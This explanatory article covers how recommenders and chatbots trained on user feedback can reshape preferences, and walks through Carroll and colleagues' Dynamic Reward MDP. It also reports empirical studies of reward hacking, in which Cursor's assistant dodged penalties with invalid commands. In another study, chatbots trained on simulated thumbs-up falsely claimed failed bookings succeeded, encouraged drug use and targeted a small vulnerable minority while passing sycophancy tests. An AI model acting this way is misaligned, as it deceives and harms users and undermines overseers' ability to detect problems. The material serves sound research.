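# How AI systems trained on user feedback can reshape preferences and close off options

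## How AI systems are trained on user feedback

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts, songs or products to show a person. A chatbot is software that replies to people in conversation. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what words come next. Companies train both recommender systems and chatbots partly on user feedback, meaning any signal from users that the training pushes the system to increase. People give some feedback deliberately, by rating a film or pressing a thumbs-up button. They give much more without thinking about it, through what they click, how long they watch and whether they come back the next day.

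User feedback is useful for training AI systems when success is hard to define. Nobody can write down a rule for a good joke, for example, but millions of people react to jokes every hour. But a system scored on people's reactions might raise its score by changing what people want or by leaving them fewer options. How far this happens depends on which reactions count, how engineers turn them into a score, and how far into the future the score extends.

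### Explicit and implicit feedback

Ratings, thumbs and survey answers are explicit feedback, which people give deliberately as a judgement. Clicks, watch time and return visits are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour from which engineers infer people's preferences. Even mouse movements can serve as implicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that records of these movements sharply improved predictions of which chatbot reply people preferred.

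Data on user behaviour is plentiful but hard to interpret. YouTube switched its main target from clicks to watch time around 2011–2012. One explanation, given in *Agentic AI* (2026), is that clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, though YouTube was also trying to make advertising profitable at the time. It is still unclear whether watch time tracks satisfaction any better than clicks do. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) points out that a video's length affects how long people spend watching it, whatever they think of it. Questionnaires measure satisfaction more accurately, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), but few people fill them in, and those who do may not be typical.

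A user's silence is also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a signal such as copying a chatbot's answer as depending on both whether the user liked the answer and whether they bothered to act. Suppose 60 of 100 readers like an answer and one in twenty of those copies it. The company sees three copies, but 57 of the 97 readers who did nothing also liked the answer. A system can therefore collect more copies by making people more likely to act, without anyone liking its answers more.

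Economists similarly distinguish between stated preference, which is what a person says they want, and revealed preference, which is what an observer infers they want from their choices. The two often differ. For example, a woman says she wants to stop watching short clips in bed and be asleep by eleven, but she is still watching them at half past twelve. Her stated preference is for sleep and her revealed preference is for the clips, and a recommender trained on watch time counts her late viewing as a success.

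Neither kind of evidence deserves automatic trust. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that people may answer questions dishonestly and that the wording can sway them, while reading preferences off choices assumes that people choose well. They cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann: without some normative assumption, an observer cannot work out from behaviour both what a person wants and how rational the person is. The late-night swiping fits someone who loves clips and chooses sensibly. It fits equally well someone who would rather sleep and chooses badly. Recommender engineers have mostly sided with behaviour, because, as Franklin and colleagues report, ratings did worse at predicting what users would do next. That test rather favours the winner, since it scores both kinds of data on behaviour. (Whether satisfying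 either kind of preference makes a person better off is a further question.)

### The training loop

The feedback loop starts when the company logs what the user saw, what the system produced and how the user reacted. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still use that whole conversation for training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

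Reactions exist only for outputs that people have already seen, so engineers next fit a model that can score new ones. For chatbots this is a reward model: a model that predicts how people will rate an output, whose score then trains another system. With yes-or-no data, such as a thumbs-up or none, the reward model outputs a probability, and training penalises it for giving a low probability to reactions that occurred or a high one to reactions that did not. With comparisons, where a person picks the better of two replies, engineers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each reply a score r and sets

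P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Only the difference between scores matters here, so the scores have no natural zero.

Developers then adjust the model through reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines many signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's responses.

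The company then deploys the new version, often starting with an A/B test, in which it randomly gives different users different versions and compares the results. Users' reactions to the new version feed the next round of training. This cycle can be very short. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding assistant at the software company Cursor for which it took about five hours. The people who give feedback in a later round have therefore already spent time with the system that earlier rounds produced.

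### Choosing items and composing replies

A recommender works from a catalogue. When Twitter published its ranking formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explained the core of it. For each tweet, the software predicted the probability p of each kind of engagement, such as a like or a reply, multiplied each probability by a weight w, and added up the results:

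score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Tweets with higher scores appeared higher in the feed. X (Twitter's later name) has since released a version that uses a newer model for the predictions but still ranks posts by a weighted combination of them. Such a system affects its users only by selecting and ordering posts that others made.

A chatbot generates its replies instead of picking them from a catalogue. Training changes the network that produces all of them, so a reward meant for one situation can change behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in which a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, however, these mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy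 instructions. Some of the affected outputs then went into the training data of later models, which reinforced the pattern. This reward was based on a style the company had chosen rather than on users' reactions, but a reward model trained on thumbs-up data changes the network in the same way.

### The optimisation horizon

The optimisation horizon is how far into the future the rewards that a system is trained to maximise extend. A recommender that picks whatever the user is likeliest to click next has a horizon of one step. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows what such a system ignores by splitting monthly use into three factors:

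usage per month = reward per recommendation × recommendations per session × sessions per month.

Suppose clickbait raises clicks per recommendation from 0.10 to 0.12 but annoys people enough that they open the app 15 times a month instead of 20. With 50 recommendations per session, each person's monthly clicks fall from 100 to 90. A one-step recommender measures only the increase in clicks per recommendation, not the drop in visits.

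Longer horizons are in commercial use. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre et al., 2023) describes a podcast recommender at Spotify whose reward is the number of days on which the listener returns to a recommended podcast over the next 59 days. Waiting two months for each result would make learning very slow, so the researchers built a model that forecasts the total from the first few days. A longer horizon does not necessarily serve listeners well, because return visits could reflect enjoyment or habit and the count does not distinguish between them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) treats adjusting the horizon as a useful but imperfect way to change how much a system gains from influencing its users.

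### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of a chatbot trained on ordinary users' reactions. The researchers worked with the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. They chose it partly because it correlated with retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting. A ten-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, and people who already like a product probably leave more hearts and also stay longer.

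Users give a Love reaction to about 0.1% of messages. To get enough of these reactions, the team assembled a million labelled examples and raised the share with a Love to 10%. They trained a reward model, P[Love], on these examples to estimate the chance that a reply would receive one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests.

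Han and colleagues then trained three versions of Meta's Llama 3 language model, varying only the weight on P[Love]. For all three, they gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward, fitted to expert annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 to a safety reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
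|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The gains are relative, so 28% means going from 1 heart per thousand messages to about 1.28. The larger gain looks solid, but the smaller one is less certain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. The experiment assigned users, who can each send many prompts. Helpfulness fell as the Love weight rose. Han and colleagues put the losses at 4% and 16%, but the score has no natural zero, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages. In their summary they describe the result as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous for the version with the higher Love weight.

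The best-known result is the models' goodbyes. The version with the most weight on Love began using phrases like "bye, sending love!" and sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Even the version with a weight of 0.1 answered one mid-conversation greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day and signing off. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The models learned to say goodbye because people tend to leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Engineers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system scores well by exploiting a quirk of the reward.

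Still, if the two-to-one ratio held in the live test, the extra goodbyes would account for only roughly two of the 28 percentage points gained. Most of the rest presumably came from tone. Replies grew more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

A Love records only that a person inclined to press the heart felt warmly at one moment. Someone who gets a correct answer about a tax form and closes the tab gives no feedback. A Love also can't record anything that happens later, such as whether the advice worked. P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people seldom give a Love to a chatbot that turns them down. Han and colleagues say that P[Love] on its own would overweight positive tone, and they recommend using it only alongside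 other checks.

### Company practice in 2026

A later Meta project was more cautious with such signals and more open about its goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model built to increase user engagement with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict user signals, such as whether a person would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the model that predicted thumbs-ups favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common, so the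 model favoured flattery as well, a problem similar to the one OpenAI had with its GPT-4o update of April 2025. The team used two of the signals, but only to help select example replies for training.

Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement. The exception was version 12, which the reward model fitted to user traffic scored above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, even though the depth of real engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning. This rule detects when the reward model no longer predicts engagement, but it would not detect whether engagement had stopped reflecting what users want. The team tracks safety and other qualities separately.

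Coding provides clearer feedback, because a programmer either keeps an edit or discards it. Jackson and colleagues trained Cursor's assistant on user reactions that usually arrived within an hour. In a live test, 2.28% more of its edits survived and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But this assistant learned to hack its reward too. Because the team discarded examples with invalid commands, it learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it never wrote could not lower its reward. The engineers caught both problems and changed the reward.

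Written feedback can contain far more information than a heart or a thumbs-up. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had language models revise flawed replies with and without seeing a user's complaint. On replies with planted errors and simulated complaints, a small model fixed 77.9% with the complaint and 42.7% without it, while a larger model fixed 95.6% with it and 86.3% without it. Complaints from real conversations helped by similar margins, though the automatic check of whether those revisions had worked agreed only weakly with human annotators. Another AI judged pairs of revisions from the real conversations in which only the revision informed by feedback had solved the problem, and it preferred that revision in just 34% to 54% of cases. A company that replaces its users' complaints with an AI judge may therefore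 lose the corrections it most needs.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The detailed accounts of live feedback training at Meta, OpenAI and Cursor all come from the companies' own staff.

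## What preference shaping is and why feedback training can reward it

Preference shaping is a change in what a person wants that would not have happened without an AI system, whether or not anyone intended it. Training on user feedback readily allows it, because if earlier versions altered people's tastes, the next version learns from the altered tastes.

Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking for something. This includes both a considered commitment to vegetarianism and a faint urge to check the phone at breakfast. They also stress that preferences and behaviour cause each other, since people come to like what they keep choosing. So a system that at first changes only behaviour, say by making the "next episode" button easier to reach, may eventually change preferences too.

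### Measuring change against a baseline

The definition compares what happened with what would have happened without the system. Suppose jazz makes up 10% of a man's listening in January and 40% in December, and a recommender chose most of what he heard. If he would have reached 25% anyway, because his new flatmate plays the saxophone, the recommender accounts for only 15 points of the 30-point rise. If he would have reached 50% without it, the recommender kept his share of jazz 10 points lower, which is also shaping.

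The January figure is a flawed baseline, although it is the only one anyone can observe. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that people change even when nobody manipulates them, and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed.

Shaping also comes in degrees. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests treating a person's preferences as probabilities over the things they might choose, then measuring how far those probabilities have moved from where a baseline policy would have left them. The paper proposes a cap on the total divergence over a period and another on the shift in any single step, to limit large or rapid changes that come mainly from the system.

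### Learning, informing, persuading and manipulating

Learning a preference means finding out what a person already wants, but in a company's logs it can look exactly like shaping, which changes what the person wants. If the click rate on true-crime videos climbs from 5% to 15%, the recommender may have got better at finding the people who like them, or people may have come to like them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a gradual shift in users' preferences towards whatever is commercially or politically valuable. The system then appears to serve the user's own wishes, although it created them.

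Changing a belief is also different from changing a preference. A woman who stops ordering satay because a chatbot tells her it contains peanuts, to which she is allergic, still likes satay. She will order it again if she learns that this restaurant uses sunflower seeds. But a man whose chatbot has spent months praising bare rooms may go on wanting them even after he learns that its claims about clutter and stress were false. Most real cases are less clear. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, whose formal model comes later in this section, think that new beliefs and passing states, such as having just eaten breakfast, should generally not count as changed preferences. But they point out that current methods of inferring preferences from feedback cannot cleanly separate preferences from beliefs and passing states.

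Manipulation is harder to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find four ingredients in the existing definitions, which combine them in various ways:

- **Incentive:** the influence increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
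- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

They think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent to it, and coercion if people know about it but do not assent. Coercion works by leaving someone only one acceptable option. They treat deception as a kind of manipulation that involves causing a belief the deceiver thinks is false. Manipulation can also rely only on true statements, as when someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes.

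None of the four ingredients is easy to apply. If covertness means that users don't know how a system works, nearly every AI system is covert. Almost everyone knows that an algorithm ranks their feed, but hardly anyone understands how, including in some respects the engineers. Harm is also hard to apply, because some influence that bypasses deliberation seems to do good. For example, making donation the default on organ-donor forms greatly increases registrations, largely because few people bother to opt out.

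Manipulation and preference shaping overlap, but either can occur without the other. A fake countdown timer can manipulate someone into buying a coat they regret by the evening, with no lasting effect on what they want. Preference shaping can also happen openly, without manipulation.

### Three hard cases

A girl of twelve starts piano lessons because she wants to play film themes. Four years later she mostly wants to play Bach, and without her teacher she might never have heard the piece that changed her taste. If the teacher were an AI system, this would be preference shaping. It seems better to accept that result than to count it against the definition, because a music teacher who left every pupil's taste untouched would not be a good teacher. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say something similar about software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which influences students by design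 and would be useless if it didn't. "Shaping" therefore has to be a neutral word. The piano lessons are not manipulation, since the girl knows what they are for and is happy to take them.

The second case is a man who joins a social network to follow his football club. The feed shows him a few angry posts about referees, he clicks, and it shows him more. Six months later he looks for angry posts, on this network and elsewhere, and match reports bore him. This counts as shaping even though nobody at the company wanted it, unless something else explains the change. He may have had the taste all along, and the feed only revealed it. Or he may click on more angry posts only because the feed now shows him more of them. Offering him the same mixture of posts before and after would help show whether his taste had changed or only the selection. He might also have soured without the feed, because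 his club was relegated that season, and checking that requires a comparison with similar fans who never used it.

Real platforms present the same difficulty. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say the spread of angry posts and clickbait is consistent with recommenders learning to exploit people's reactions, but that the way posts move through networks, and supply and demand for such material, probably explain at least part of it.

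Finally, a person may ask for the change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender to influence them to learn more mathematics. If the recommender succeeds, and the change would not have happened otherwise, this too is preference shaping. The request matters to whether anyone should object, but it may not cover every method of producing the change. Suppose the recommender succeeds by making its user anxious about falling behind her colleagues. She might have refused that method even though she asked for the result. Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as about which ones they end up with. They cite an argument that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people cannot properly understand why they have the preferences it gives them.

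### Disagreement over the baseline

Each of these verdicts depends on what would have happened without the system, which can mean several things. For a social media feed, Carroll, Foote and colleagues list comparisons that researchers have used: posts in reverse chronological order, random posts, another company's recommender, and no platform at all. Suppose the football fan ends up choosing angry posts 40% of the time, and would have chosen them 30% of the time with a chronological feed, 45% with a rival's feed and 20% with no social network. Depending on the comparison, the company's feed raised his taste for angry posts by 10 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or raised it by 20.

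None of these baselines is neutral. A chronological feed favours people who post often. A person who leaves a social network still has friends who use it and talk about what they see there, whereas closing the network would change the friends too. Choosing a baseline is even harder for chatbots, because without one a person might have asked a search engine, a relative or nobody.

*Constructive Alignment* lets the baseline vary with context and suggests a human tutor as the comparison for education. By that standard, an AI piano teacher that turned pupils towards Bach as often as human teachers do would show no excess influence, even though it had changed those pupils' preferences. The comparison is a sensible way to check whether the software goes beyond accepted practice, but it does not measure preference shaping as defined, which is whether the software changed anyone's preferences.

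The baseline is also not a standard of what is good for people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that users might become more polarised without the recommender, in which case a feed that kept them moderate would be shaping them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues still keep the idea of a baseline because they see no way to say that a system influenced someone without saying relative to what. They recommend more caution about influence where the baseline is especially hard to specify.

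### The Dynamic Reward MDP

Showing that feedback training can reward preference shaping requires a model in which preferences can change. The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process (MDP), has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step and never changes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

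Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop that last restriction. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person;
- A, the actions open to the AI system;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′ when the system takes action a in state s with the person in cognitive state θ;
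- R_θ, a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ.

The important change is in T, where an action can alter the person as well as the world. θ stands for anything about the person that affects how they would score a step, including their beliefs, moods and preferences. So "influence" in this model covers more than preference shaping.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues concluded that keeping an ordinary MDP and treating θ as part of its state does not help much. The same person may score the same step differently before and after θ changes, and somebody still has to decide which score counts.

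There are several ways to decide, and three of them resemble current practice. Write θ_t for the person's cognitive state at step t and H for the optimisation horizon, counted in steps. The real-time reward objective is

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ_H₋₁(step H−1),

so the person scores each step as they are when it happens. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks comes close to this, because every click comes from the user of that moment.

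Under the final reward objective, the person as they are at the end scores every step, including the early ones:

R_θ_H(step 0) + R_θ_H(step 1) + … + R_θ_H(step H−1).

A thumbs-up for a whole conversation works roughly this way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues put the usual training of chatbots on human ratings in the same category if each word or word fragment counts as a step, because raters judge a reply after reading it and it may have swayed them as they read.

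A myopic objective counts only the current step, as scored by the current person. Many recommenders work like this, and so does chatbot training if one counts a whole reply as a single step. That the same training method fits two categories shows how loose the correspondence is, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues say openly that it depends on idealised assumptions. (Scoring everything by the person's original preferences is another possibility, with lock-in as one of its dangers.)

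The definition of an influence incentive comes in stages. First take an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. The way the person's cognitive state would develop under that policy is its natural evolution. A policy influences the person if it makes any difference to the probabilities of the possible sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

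An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. If even one optimal policy left the person to develop naturally, a system could get the highest possible score without influencing them.

### The conspiracy example

Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Bob. At each step an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows:

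| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

Under real-time reward, natural Bob scores the first dose at −100, and influenced Bob scores each later dose at +100. Over H steps, constant influence therefore earns 100(H − 2), and constant inaction earns 10H.

| Horizon | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
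| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob scores lower than not influencing him over two steps but higher over three, and each further step adds 90 to the difference. The best policy under this objective turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he strongly dislikes the idea at the start.

Final reward is worse, because it creates the incentive to convert Bob even with a horizon of one step. Once converted, Bob scores the step that converted him at +100, while unconverted Bob would have scored inaction at +10. Unconverted Bob scores the conversion at −100, but that score isn't counted.

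A myopic system leaves natural Bob alone because a reward of 10 is higher than −100. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies, the system keeps showing him more conspiracy content.

The numbers alone cannot establish that natural Bob is right and that the objective should have followed his preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, and energised Diana scores it at +100. Many people who side with natural Bob will side with energised Diana, or at least hesitate. In both examples, no policy is best for both versions of the person. The model can show that an incentive to influence exists, but whether the influence is objectionable depends on facts the model leaves out.

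A defender of real-time reward might say that if the scores are correct, Bob's long and contented life as a conspiracy theorist outweighs one bad step. The defender might add that natural Bob could have scored the prospect at minus ten thousand if he hated it enough. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reply that this invites a bidding war, in which natural Bob lowers his score to block the change, influenced Bob raises his to secure it, and neither has a reason to stop.

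The defence also assumes that a point from one Bob is equivalent to a point from the other, which another of their examples makes hard to believe. Here the original person gives inaction 5 and influence 0, while the changed person gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Over three steps, inaction earns only 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system is therefore rewarded for making the person score more generously, even though both the original and the changed person prefer to be left alone. Ratings and reactions can have the same problem, because people differ in how freely they give them and one person's habits can change.

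### What longer horizons do

Bob's case is an instance of a more general result that Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove for real-time reward in a simple class of models. These models have finitely many states and no randomness, and the person has two possible cognitive states and can never return to the first after leaving it. Suppose that, in the long run, some policy earns more reward per step from the changed person than any policy could earn without making the change. Then every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough.

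The reasoning is like that for an investment. Changing the person has a one-off cost, C, and each later step brings an extra gain, g. After h steps the net gain is about gh − C, which is positive once h is greater than C/g. For Bob, C is 200 and g is 90, so influence pays after 2.2 steps, which in whole steps means three. (The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, who reverts whenever the system does nothing, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

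The condition about the long run matters because some influence increases total reward only for a while. In a variant from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, a system spends two steps changing someone, with a reward of −10 for each. The changed person then gives it 9, 8, 7 and so on, one point less each step as the novelty wears off, while inaction earns 1 per step. Influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Over shorter horizons, the later rewards don't make up for the initial losses, and from 16 steps they have fallen so far that inaction is better again.

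A longer horizon also allows more kinds of influence. Training that counts rewards only five steps ahead cannot teach a system a plan that needs ten, such as slowly building a habit in the user. This suggests keeping the horizon as short as possible to limit influence.

### Why short horizons do not solve the problem

Clickbait is the standard counterexample. A one-step recommender favours it because the recommender ignores later visits. Carroll, Foote and colleagues model it as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which clickbait also changes the readers. Readers who trust the feed at first score clickbait higher than ordinary news, but it leaves them disillusioned, and they give lower scores from then on.

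Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting reader gives news a score of 10 and clickbait 12, while a reader disillusioned by clickbait gives news 5 and clickbait less. A recommender with a horizon of one picks clickbait. With a horizon of two, clickbait followed by news totals 17, news twice totals 20, and news followed by clickbait totals 22. A recommender planning for a known final step would therefore show clickbait at the end of the session. One that makes a new two-step plan after each item keeps showing news, because clickbait is always the second step of its plan. In this example, the incentive to show clickbait comes from the short horizon, and lengthening the horizon removes it.

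A horizon of one limits only what training counts, so a myopic recommender can still serve the same reader every day for years, changing them a little each time. The same goes for chatbots. Carroll, Foote and colleagues write that a chatbot with a horizon of one reply can still learn sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

Fixing one of these dangers can also create the other. If a company lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, the system may be able to increase its reward by cultivating a compulsive habit in users, which a one-step system could not have planned. Shortening the horizon again to remove the habit brings back the clickbait. Carroll, Foote and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, but it follows directly from how the horizon works, and it means that no single setting is safe for every product.

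It can be hard to tell what horizon a system has. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching over the whole session. That prediction covered everything that happened later in the session, including how the user responded to later recommendations, although the system looked myopic because it simply took the video with the best prediction. A company can retrain such a predictor on fresh data after each deployment. The new predictions improve the choice of video, which changes how sessions unfold, and the next round of training learns from those changed sessions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle converges on the policy that is best over the whole session, just as explicit long-horizon training would. They doubt that real systems behave so neatly, because accurate predictions are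 difficult, audiences change, and companies filter and reorder the results. Still, the longest period covered by any metric in the training may be a better guide to a recommender's horizon than the engineers' description of it.

### Influence without intention

If outputs that shift people's tastes tend to get higher scores, training will favour those outputs. This can happen without the system or its engineers planning the shift, and without anything in the system representing it.

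Carroll, Foote and colleagues define an influence incentive broadly enough to include pure side effects. In their extreme example, a system is rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible, so its reward doesn't depend on people. But if random behaviour would change someone's preferences, every optimal policy changes them, and the definition applies. Other researchers use a narrower notion, the instrumental control incentive, which requires a causal path from the system's action, through the person, to the reward. This covers a recommender that gains future clicks by altering the user, but not the random system.

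The broader definition suits anyone who mainly wants to know whether people will change. It gives weaker grounds for blaming the objective, because the random system gets no reward for its influence, which only accompanies the behavior that is rewarded. In Bob's case, the influence itself is rewarded, so both definitions apply.

Intent may still matter in deciding what counts as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues worry that a definition without intent would cover a system that behaved covertly and harmfully once while exploring at random. Including intent would limit the term to systems that reliably act on their incentives. However, researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for safety whether or not a system has it.

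### What the argument assumes

Training rarely finds the optimal policy, so an influence incentive does not guarantee influence. The system must also be able to influence people. If Bob dismissed every conspiracy theory he saw, showing him more would only lose the system points.

The system must also discover during training that influencing the user raises its total score. In Bob's case, it has to try an action that scores −100 and then continue for two more steps before its total exceeds what it would get by doing nothing. A system that gives up after the first bad score will learn to avoid conspiracy theories. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list ordinary reasons why a system might never act on an incentive, including limited data, too little training, low capacity, and settling on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

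Several features of commercial training make discovery easier than this suggests. A system can learn how to influence Bob from thousands of other people who react as he does. Some of them will already be conspiracy theorists, and their high scores will be in the data from the first day. The search also continues across training runs. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that when companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their systems, the process may push towards long-term strategies that raise profits, even if each version optimises only a short-term measure.

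The remaining assumption is that the changed person scores the system higher, by enough to offset any score lost in making the change. This can easily fail. If influenced Bob gave everything −100, converting him would never raise the total score, however long the horizon. If the angry football fan deletes the app in the spring, training a recommender on a full year of visits would discourage making him angry, though training on this week's clicks would not. The system is trained on the score rather than the person's welfare, so a change that ruins someone's sleep counts against it only if the effect shows up in the feedback.

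These assumptions can be tested, but the DR-MDP examples do not test them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues present the examples as proof that such failures are possible, and they call for work in realistic settings with real human data. In their 2024 paper, they considered it an open question whether recommenders in actual use had discovered harmful long-term strategies of this kind.

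## What feedback training has done to chatbots and their users

Researchers have since tested parts of this argument on chatbots. They have studied what a model learns when trained on user feedback, whether users approve of the result, and whether users' own wants or judgements change. These questions are separate because a chatbot may learn to flatter people who see through it, and someone may enjoy a month of flattery and still want the same things afterwards. So far the evidence is good on what models can learn, fair on what users approve of, and thin on whether users change.

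### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to earn thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models, which also rated the replies. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings after each round of conversations. The method needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each conversation, which a thumbs-up button supplies.

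The conversations lasted one or two exchanges. They came in four settings, each with a weakness in the feedback that a model could exploit.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and likes encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with tips on how to do it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, cannot see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | To say falsely that the booking worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
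| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and may rate later replies higher after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion in the question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers because their method explores only by random sampling, so it can reinforce a reply only if the model already happens to produce it. The formal argument relies on the assumption that a system will discover which kinds of influence are rewarded, and in these settings the models did so easily. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the starting model, showed the same pattern.

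### Targeting a small minority

Few real users in a therapy-like conversation would give a thumbs-up to encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most simulated users were now independent and rewarded sensible advice, but a small share were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and rewarded such encouragement. Background notes on each user contained hints about which type they were.

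Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training would favour this because it earns the most positive feedback. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and each user gives a thumbs-up only to the kind of reply they like. Giving everyone sensible advice earns 980 thumbs-up and encouraging everyone earns 20, but a model that tells the two groups apart earns all 1,000.

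Such a model is hard to detect. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored no worse than the original model, and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users was indistinguishable from the original. Anyone sampling that model's conversations at random would have seen good advice about 98% of the time.

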